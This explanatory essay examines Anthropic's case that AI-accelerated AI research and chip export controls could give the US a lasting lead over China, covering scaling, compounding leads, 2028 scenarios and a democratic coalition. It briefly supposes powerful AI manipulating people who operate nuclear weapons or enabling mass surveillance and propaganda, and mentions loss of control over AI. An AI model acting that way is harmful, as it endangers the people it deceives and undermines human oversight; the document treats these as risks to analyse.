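# Anthropic's argument that self-improving AI could give the United States a lasting lead over China

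## AI models, chips and AI that helps build AI

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that hold conversations, write code and carry out computer tasks. Since 2024 its leaders have argued that AI able to help build better AI could turn a modest American lead over China into a durable one. They conclude that the United States should apply strict export controls, which are government rules that ban or require a license for foreign sales of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. They also want a coalition of democracies to gain and hold the lead. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this coalition an "entente" in an October 2024 essay.

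Would AI that speeds up its own development let the leading country widen its lead permanently, or would the other country stay close behind, as Chinese developers have so far? If a lasting lead is possible, can chip controls secure it without pushing the leading country to develop AI faster than it safely can?

### Who speaks for Anthropic

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. He later worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026), he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in December 2020 after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI, and launched Anthropic four weeks later. Another co-founder, Jack Clark, wrote about supercomputers and neural networks as a journalist before he became OpenAI's policy director, according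 to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He now leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic set up to study the effects of frontier AI and tell the public about them.

Tarun Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security policy. He previously coordinated technology and national security on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He made his fullest case for chip controls in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025.

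All three have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and its *Announcements* give 10 November 2026 as the start of the roadshow for its stock-market listing. Amodei has denied that export controls are a way to avoid competition. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cites as a sacrifice Anthropic's refusal since September 2025 to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. That presumably costs it some revenue, though it also keeps Claude away from rivals who might copy it. Anthropic also doesn't speak for the US government. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted its technology after a standoff over military uses, and Anthropic was challenging the decision in court as of August, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs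 chief*.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are recent examples. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs become useful.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model predicts what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's numbers in a way that would have improved those predictions. The arithmetic is simple, but training a frontier model takes so much of it that thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months.

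The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. In 2024 developers began to use this method on a larger scale to train models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The method needs chips both to produce a great many attempts and to adjust the model's numbers based on them.

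Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each answer takes far less computation than training does, but the total becomes large when millions of people use the model or when a single task runs for hours.

AI companies also use chips for research. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei observed that these companies own many more chips than they need to train their headline models. They use the rest to test ideas and to train models that are not yet ready for release. His example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models had just alarmed investors. DeepSeek's own paper gave a cost of about $6 million for training one model. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, the company had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which he estimated cost around $1 billion. The second figure is closer to what a company must spend to be able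 to discover how to do such a training run.

In AI, "compute" means both the chips used to train and run models and the computing work done on those chips.

### Scaling laws and compute multipliers

Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document, while still at OpenAI, that models improve smoothly and fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Amodei illustrates them with hypothetical figures, in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

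A "compute multiplier" is an improvement, perhaps to the model's design or to how it runs on the chips, that gets the same result from less compute. In Amodei's illustration, a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million, and that of the 60% model from $100 million to $50 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and rarely finds one of about 10x.

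His figures fit a simple formula. If C is the training budget in millions of dollars and m is the multiplier, then

score (in %) = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(m × C).

A company that discovers a 2x multiplier and keeps its budget at $10 million therefore moves from 40% to about 46%. Only the product of the two quantities matters, so a developer with half as many chips as a rival can match it by using methods that are twice as good. Much of the later dispute depends on this, because methods can spread between the United States and China through published papers or engineers who change jobs, whereas chips have to be physically shipped.

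In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better methods raised efficiency about 1.68x a year. In January 2025 he guessed that the figure was "maybe" 4x a year, this time including gains from better hardware and from running models more efficiently. If he was right, a developer whose methods and hardware were a year out of date would need four times the budget to match an up-to-date rival. He also called the whole scaling picture a crude average, since models differ in what they are good at.

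Amodei argues that cheaper training increases the demand for chips, because a smarter model is worth so much that companies put all the savings into training a better one.

### From writing code to choosing the research

Until recently, people found all the multipliers. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro in June 2026, describes how that share grew inside one company.

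AI first helped build AI by writing code. When Anthropic built the first Claude, between 2021 and 2023, its staff wrote all the code by hand. Then chatbots began to produce short snippets, which engineers copied into their own files. From 2025, coding agents, which are models that can use software tools as well as answer questions, wrote and edited entire files. By mid-2026, agents were running the code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase.

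The next step is running experiments, which overlaps with research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand. In a more open-ended trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

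Human researchers still choose the direction of the work by deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Favaro and Clark reported that Claude was far behind skilled people at this. But they doubted that people would keep this advantage for long, since most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. How much AI speeds up a laboratory's work is contested.

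Anthropic's own texts use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, which can make events look more abrupt than they were. Favaro and Clark use it only for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human involved, and they wrote in June that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, but he meant the process rather than the end point. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he was distinguishing AI that helps developers from "full" recursive self-improvement without human participation. The broader sense matters more for a contest between countries, because a lead could start to grow well before AI development no longer needs human researchers.

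Favaro and Clark expect that, at the end point of AI self-improvement, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find further efficiencies. A shortage of skilled researchers would no longer be the main limit. The dependence on compute connects the argument about self-improvement to the argument about chips.

Amodei expects what he calls "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work as millions of copies at once. He also describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted twelve times in one of his essays.

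### Lag, capability gap and following close behind

Two cars are driving along the same road, the second ten minutes behind the first. At 30 kilometres an hour, they are 5 kilometres apart. If both speed up to 120 and stay ten minutes apart, the distance grows to 20 kilometres.

The ten minutes correspond to the lag, the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The kilometres correspond to the capability gap, the difference between what the leader's and the follower's models can do at the same moment. Amodei was stating a lag when he described DeepSeek's model as close to American models seven to ten months older. How large a capability gap those months represent depends on how fast the field is moving. If automated research speeds up both countries equally, the lag can stay constant while the capability gap widens. A lead compounds only if being ahead makes further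 progress faster, as if the first car gained engine power with every kilometre it covered.

The follower also has advantages. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and keeps pace with far less effort because there is less wind. The article calls this "drafting", though the more usual name is fast following. A fast follower stays close to the leader at lower cost by using the leader's outputs, published ideas and proven methods, along with cheaper second-hand data. It can skip the experiments that failed for the leader, or pay less for the same specialised practice problems the leader used to train its models.

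The best-known form of fast following is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that, according to the Trump administration and American developers, Chinese firms distil American models without permission.

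### Who makes the chips

Chhabra told the Senate that a country needs energy, talent and compute to stay at the frontier of AI, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, which by his figures was over ten times what the United States added. It also produces far more science and engineering graduates. Chips are therefore the only input that the United States and its allies can hope to withhold.

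The United States can hope to limit China's access to advanced AI chips because so few companies do the difficult work of making them. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. To print the finest circuits onto silicon, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. China's strongest alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series of AI chips. Export restrictions bar China from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese factories must use older equipment. Chhabra, an advocate of the controls, said that these factories struggle to make advanced chips in quantity. He put the best American-designed chips at around four times the capability of China's best, with output probably about a hundred times larger. His figures date from 2025 and draw on testimony by US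 Commerce Department officials.

Governments can restrict both finished chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra thinks the machines offer more lasting leverage, because buyers can stockpile or smuggle chips, while a complete set of chipmaking equipment is exceptionally hard to reproduce. Washington needs other governments' help with both. The Dutch government has to agree to restrictions on ASML, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also have firms in the supply chain, so an entente would serve a practical purpose as well as a political one.

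In September 2026 Amodei added a further aim, which he calls pacing. It means slowing improvement in AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that work on safety can keep up. He still wants the democracies to stay ahead while they do this. The two aims seem to conflict, since a leader who slows down gives the follower time to catch up. How badly they conflict depends on how much of the follower's speed comes from building on the leader's advances.

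## Anthropic's argument for a lasting US lead, step by step

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, and the model it was built on had cost much less to train than comparable American models. Some people concluded that export controls did not work. About a week later, Amodei replied in an essay that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Most of what Anthropic has since written about a lasting American lead develops a few paragraphs near the end of that essay.

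### One great power in AI, or two

Amodei first argued that DeepSeek's low training cost fit an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, was also weaker than the best American models, by what he generously put at a factor of two in compute. Together, these differences meant V3 would have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as American models a year older. Eight times DeepSeek's reported cost of about $6 million is $48 million, which is comparable to what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost, "a few $10M's". For Amodei, the new fact was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

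He thought R1 was also partly a result of good timing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He expected this to change quickly once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this kind of training.

Amodei then forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He said several American companies would certainly have the chips, but he did not know whether China would.

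If China gets the chips, Amodei wrote, the world is bipolar, and both the United States and China have powerful AI and make extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He doubted that this balance would last, because China could probably direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and, with its larger industrial base, might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China can't get the chips, the world is unipolar "at least temporarily", and only the United States and its allies have such models. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

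Amodei hedged that sentence heavily, calling it "unclear" whether the unipolar world would last and claiming only "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage. In a footnote, he also limited the aim to keeping China from military dominance, and said he wanted everyone, including people in authoritarian countries, to share in the medical and scientific benefits. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that American companies could do both by renting Chinese users time on their models for cancer drugs or energy research and blocking requests about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. Anthropic has since moved away from that idea. It stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and Chhabra asked Congress that December to consider industry-wide restrictions on access to frontier models.

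### The seven premises

Put together from this essay and the later texts, the argument has seven premises:

1. Powerful AI is likely to arrive within a few years.
2. Compute decides who can build it.
3. AI speeds up AI research.
4. A lead in AI therefore compounds.
5. A lead in AI turns into national power.
6. A lead held by democracies is better than parity or a Chinese lead.
7. Export controls can secure that lead.

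**Powerful AI is near (1).** The argument depends on timing because Amodei accepts that China will eventually make competitive chips. He told ChinaTalk that this would probably take 10 to 15 years. A month later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said 10 or 20 years and granted that US export controls might be stimulating China's chip industry. The controls can therefore delay China only for a limited time, and powerful AI has to arrive within that time. If it took until the 2040s, the United States would have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and gained little in return.

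Amodei has given several estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. He wrote *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. In it, they called powerful AI likely by 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in two to four years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, he wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and that there was a very strong chance of it within the next few.

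**Compute decides who builds it (2).** Pottinger (2026) told a House committee that China's lack of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. Chhabra more cautiously told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant "controllable" factor, which is a claim about what Washington can influence and leaves open how much talent or ideas matter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the strongest claim, that talent, data and better algorithms all matter but each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". The company's main evidence is that models have improved with compute for more than a decade, and that most of the gains have come from using more of it.

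Amodei argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that cheaper training makes it more important to keep a rival from training the best models. If a mediocre model that used to cost $1 billion now costs $10 million, then $1 billion buys a much better model than before. Chips also matter after training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects a developer to reuse the chips that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, so a country short of chips would have fewer of these "geniuses" even if it stole the model.

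**AI speeds up AI research (3).** In January 2025 Amodei wrote that AI would "eventually" help make smarter AI. A year later he wrote that it was already doing so and had substantially sped up Anthropic's work on its next models. He thought the company might be only one or two years from having one generation of AI build the next autonomously.

**A lead compounds (4).** Anthropic argues that a lead compounds because finding better methods itself takes compute. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Each improvement lets every chip do more, and the better models take over more of the research. Anthropic therefore describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Faster research alone would not make a lead compound, because research could speed up equally in both countries.

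For its lead to grow this way, the leader has to improve its methods faster than the follower and keep the improvements to itself. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the leader has ten times the follower's chips and both start with equally good methods. If the leader's extra experiments make its methods four times as efficient each year, while the follower's become three times as efficient, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10 to about 13 after one year and 18 after two. But if the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader finds it, the advantage stays at 10, however fast both improve. Amodei has doubts about whether the improvements can be kept secret. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are just a few lines of code, that people were surely trying to steal them, and that they might be succeeding.

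**A lead turns into national power (5).** In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as anyone else. He lists four ways a government could use such AI to seize or keep power. It could run swarms of autonomous drones too large for any army to beat, read the world's communications to find dissenters before they organise, tailor propaganda to each person over years, and plan strategy with AI as a "virtual Bismarck". He says a country without comparable AI would be as outmatched as mice in a war against humans.

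Amodei takes up two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons might still deter an attack. He isn't sure they would, because powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country might also take over another through surveillance and propaganda, without there ever being a moment when a nuclear response made sense. He admits that none of this may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. The second objection is that countries can defend themselves, using drones to counter drones and better cyberdefence to counter better cyberattacks. Amodei replies that such defences need AI about as good as the attacker's, so security would depend on a balance of power in AI. That balance may not last if leads compound.

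Others at Anthropic put more conditions on turning AI into power. Chhabra warned the Senate that the United States could "sprint ahead" on frontier models and still lose if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them. By his figures, China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. The same AI might therefore be worth more to China than to the United States.

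**A democratic lead is the best outcome (6).** Amodei opposes a Chinese lead because he thinks AI could remove a limit on repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He says his concern is with China's system of government, and that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims.

Amodei needs a separate case against parity, and he gives several reasons. Besides citing China's industrial advantages, he told ChinaTalk that two evenly matched countries would each have every reason to keep pushing ahead, and that American safety laws would fail because opponents could rightly object that "China will just jump ahead." In *The Adolescence of Technology* he adds that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with autocrats secure inside their own. He also sees dangers in a democratic lead. His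 list of those who might misuse AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democratic governments second and AI companies fourth. He would still arm democracies, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. Who would belong to a coalition of democracies, and on what terms, is a separate question.

**Export controls can secure the lead (7).** In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He argued that the controls were never meant to stop a purchase as small as DeepSeek's. In his view, a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade, roughly the value of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips, but $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still.

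### What the conclusion can't do without

The premises support two conclusions, which Anthropic often states together: a prediction that the United States could turn its present lead into a lasting one, and advice that it should deny China advanced chips.

The prediction depends on compounding. Without it, the controls would give the United States a head start that shrinks as China's chip industry matures. Compounding requires that AI speeds up research, that compute is decisive, that controls hold, and that all this happens before China can make its own chips. The prediction doesn't depend on the premises about national power and democracy, because a lead could last for decades and still turn out to be useless or harmful.

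If a lead brought no power, or if parity were safer, there would be little reason to withhold chips from China. But the advice to withhold them could still hold if the lead did not compound. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it could spend six months of that making its AI safe and still be in front. A lead only has to last a while for that purpose. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it a "buffer" that the democracies can use to build AI more carefully, an idea he took further in September 2026 when he called for pacing.

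So someone could accept Anthropic's advice on chips and reject its prediction. If leads in AI don't compound, the claim about a lasting advantage is wrong, but much of the case for controls still holds. Compounding would make that case more urgent, because a Chinese lead could compound too. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the leader in powerful AI might be able to extend its lead and become hard to catch, and that no authoritarian country should get there first.

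### How the claim changed

Anthropic became less confident in this argument during January 2025. In their piece published on 6 January, Amodei and Pottinger wrote that gains in AI would "likely compound on one another", and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be in a much stronger position for decades. In the DeepSeek essay later that month, Amodei described this only as a possibility.

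In the ChinaTalk interview, he said that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible" and that the United States should aim for two. He was answering a question about theft, and he thought it would be hard to keep the best models from foreign spies for even two years. But he also said that while running a stolen model is fairly easy, using it to develop the next one is much harder, because its makers have tuned it to their own cluster of chips. This helps his case, because a thief would get one generation of AI and still need the means to produce the next.

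A two-year ceiling is hard to reconcile with a lead that keeps growing, unless one is measured in time and the other in capability. China could stay two years behind while the capability gap widened, which would give the United States a lasting advantage but not, in the strict sense, a compounding one. Amodei did not say which kind of lead he meant. He said that the plan could not be to "crush our adversaries", which he doubted would work, and that the United States would eventually have to negotiate some form of international governance, preferably from a position of strength.

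The next month he took a different tone, telling the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever established dominance in AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere". He now described the critical period as the next ten years, up from four years in the piece with Pottinger and 2030 at the latest in the ChinaTalk interview. Chhabra was more guarded that December, when he called the American lead "neither inevitable nor permanent" and asked Congress to help make it as large as possible.

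By January 2026, Amodei was describing AI self-improvement as under way, having earlier described it as a future possibility. He wrote of a "runaway advantage" as a danger. His proposal was the more modest one of slowing the autocracies down "for a few years" by denying them chips.

In the DeepSeek essay, China has powerful AI only if it gets millions of chips, whereas in Anthropic's May 2026 paper China also gets powerful AI, but later. Anthropic wrote that if the United States and its allies acted at once, they might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. The upper figure matches the ceiling Amodei gave the year before. On this account, the unipolar world would last a year or two for each new generation of models, and would last longer only if the lead compounded.

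The company no longer hedged on that point. "In short, compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", it wrote, and from there into a durable lead in AI itself. In January 2025, it had presented this as a possibility. Now it used "may" only about whether governments would act in time.

Anthropic came to trust the existing chip controls less. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei praised them as simple rules that "appear to mostly just work". Four months later, Anthropic called Chinese evasion of them "an open secret". It cited a federal case in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This requires no smuggling,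 because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that remote use worried him less because the United States could cut it off instantly. By May 2026, it was one of the main loopholes Anthropic wanted closed, and Anthropic's proposals had grown beyond chip controls to include measures such as action against distillation.

### Two scenarios for 2028

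The May 2026 paper describes two hypothetical futures. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes and China's chipmakers remain years behind. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". An American laboratory releases a model in 2028 that is a major advance, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, while Chinese companies sell theirs mainly to a few other autocracies. American and allied security teams use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before Chinese hackers can exploit them.

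Anthropic adds a political feedback loop to the technical one. It argues that a large lead would make the United States a more attractive partner, so more countries would join its side. This would enlarge the market for American AI and draw talented researchers, which would extend the lead. Beijing would then have more reason to cooperate on AI safety and trade. The company offers no evidence for this loop, and a large lead could instead push countries away if they resented depending on a few American firms.

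In the second scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, thanks to distillation, offshore data centres and American chips. Chinese laboratories have also used American models to speed up their own research. China adopts its slightly weaker AI faster, both in its economy and in its armed forces. Its hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer markets, where cheap and "good enough" products sell. They can export older Chinese chips because American chips are meeting demand in China.

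Anthropic's summary of the second scenario is more alarming than the scenario itself. In the summary, Chinese companies catch up with the frontier and even overtake America. In the full version they do neither, and the harm comes from how quickly China adopts AI that is nearly as good. The United States is still ahead but gets no security advantage from it, which weakens the link between a lead in models and national power.

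Chinese researchers' use of American models also affects whether the US lead compounds. If AI speeds up AI research, anyone with access to the best AI can share in the speed-up, including the country that is behind. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on keeping Chinese laboratories from using American models as well as American chips.

The two scenarios are of limited use for testing policy. Chip controls, distillation, enforcement and the speed of adoption all go well for the United States in one and badly in the other, so a reader can't tell which of them makes the difference. Neither scenario shows China keeping up despite tighter controls or falling behind despite looser ones.

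### A contest without a finish line

In the same paper, Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a continuing contest in four areas: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. Chhabra had listed the first three for the Senate in December. The fourth is new, and Anthropic says little about it. Anthropic thinks intelligence matters most, but that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more widely.

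This is hard to reconcile with other passages in the paper. Anthropic thinks it highly likely that people will look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and it says the chance to lock in a lead may come only once in a generation. If a lead compounds, the follower eventually has no realistic chance of catching up, and that point is effectively a finish line. If there is no such point, the United States will have to keep defending its lead, and "durable" means only that the lead can be renewed. The 12-to-24-month figure fits this weaker reading better.

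### Whether the evidence grew with the confidence

Anthropic had more evidence in May 2026 than in January 2025, but most of it concerns chips. In January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger relied on the absence of any notable cluster of Huawei chips outside China, and on a prediction by the head of ASML that China would lag 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chipmaking. The later paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls. The ratios may differ so much because the first compares the output of two companies and the second compares what two countries can use. Statements by Chinese executives also support Anthropic's argument.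 One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

Anthropic's new evidence for the claim that a lead brings power was Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is good evidence that early access to a new model can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, but much weaker evidence for the wider claims about drones, nuclear deterrence and control of the world economy.

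The claim that the lead would compound has the least evidence. Anthropic gives a plausible account of how a compute lead would produce better algorithms and then better models, but the paper doesn't measure any lead that has grown this way. The available figures don't show one either. In January 2025 Amodei placed DeepSeek's model seven to ten months behind comparable American ones, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". The comparison is rough, because the first figure describes a single model and the second is a cautious minimum for the whole field. Still, Anthropic believes the gap in chips was widening, and according to its theory the gap between models should have been widening too.

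Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stayed close through smuggled chips, offshore data centres and distillation. This may well be right, but a short lag then no longer counts against the theory, because the company can attribute it to those channels. A better test would come if the United States closed them. If the theory is right, the lag would then grow from months to a year or more and keep growing. If Chinese models still stayed only a few months behind, that would be strong evidence against the compounding premise.

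## The coalition of democracies that would hold the lead

A lead in AI could last for political reasons even if self-improving AI never widened it. If most countries sided with the leader and helped it control the supply of chips, a rival would struggle to catch up however good its engineers were. Amodei made this political argument first, in an essay published in October 2024, three months before his DeepSeek essay. *Machines of Loving Grace* said that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage".

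AI that builds better AI played only a small part in this early version of the argument. Amodei predicted in a footnote that it would probably happen but would matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would limit what smarter systems could achieve. The lasting advantage was to come mainly from an alliance, the entente.

### A carrot and a stick

Most of the essay is about how AI might cure diseases and relieve poverty. Amodei saw no similar reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He thought democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, and the entente was his "current guess" at how they could get it.

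The coalition would first get ahead by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (Amodei's "stick"). It would also offer a share of AI's benefits (his "carrot") to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they too would be better off giving up the competition to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

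Amodei hoped the plan might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and many people in the West believed that liberal democracy had won for good. He admitted that it would be very difficult and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to offer rewards and when to apply pressure.

The last step, in which autocracies accept the coalition's bargain, is the hardest to believe. Amodei also wanted democracies to send information and AI services into autocracies through channels their governments couldn't block. He imagined dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. An autocratic government that took the bargain would be making peace with a coalition that was helping its opponents remove it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a largely admiring response from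 January 2025, calls the geopolitical plan "woefully under-specified". It asks how China and every other country would react to an open American plan for lasting hegemony, and whether the attempt might itself start a war.

### RAND's word and Eisenhower's programme

Amodei took the name "entente strategy" from RAND, an American think tank that does much of its research for the US government. He wrote in a footnote that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that laid out roughly the same plan. RAND doesn't appear to have published a paper under that title, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan came from RAND. The physicist Max Tegmark, who attacks the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, also attributes the name to RAND, and reports that other people privately call the plan "hegemony" or "crush China".

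RAND has no single position on the matter. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also a RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster as the technology develops, whatever course it takes. They say this approach is not meant to win a race to advanced AI.

Amodei compares the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", the programme President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States offered other countries nuclear technology for energy, medicine and research if they promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. In both cases, the holder of a powerful technology shares its benefits in exchange for good conduct.

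Amodei calls the entente only "a bit analogous" to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and the two differ in what recipients have to promise. Eisenhower's programme didn't require them to promote democracy, and the Shah's Iran received a research reactor under it. It also didn't require the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, to stop competing, whereas the entente is meant to get its adversaries to do so.

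Suppliers of AI can also keep more control than suppliers of reactors could. A reactor stays in the recipient's country once it is built, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. A coalition that offers AI over the internet can cut off a country that breaks the rules, which makes access safer to offer but leaves the recipient more dependent on the supplier. If the coalition hands over chips instead, it has the same problem as the reactor suppliers, because the recipient keeps the chips.

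### The fuller plan of June 2026

Twenty months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* dropped the word "entente" and proposed a "global coalition" in much more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, so that companies would face similar standards everywhere and regulators could learn from each other. Amodei wants those rules to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to let governments block any that fail. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

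The members would also defend one another. Amodei says they should jointly produce cyberdefences, AI-powered drones and computing capacity for classified work, among other things, and share intelligence gathered with AI. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home. Countries could also cooperate on the economy, for example by testing and approving new medicines together and coordinating their response if AI destroyed jobs, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

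The coalition would begin with democracies that already share these values. It would then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits.

| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Democracies, with a growing circle of supporting countries | Aligned democracies first, then other states that meet the standards |
| **Inducements** | A share of AI's benefits | Chips and equipment, economic and medical benefits, mutual defence, help with economic shocks |
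| **Penalties** | Adversaries lose access to chips and equipment, become isolated and face a stronger military | Adversaries lose access to chips and equipment, and staying outside becomes less and less attractive |
| **End state** | An "eternal 1991" in which adversaries stop competing | Ideally the whole world joins; otherwise the coalition contains and outcompetes repressive regimes |

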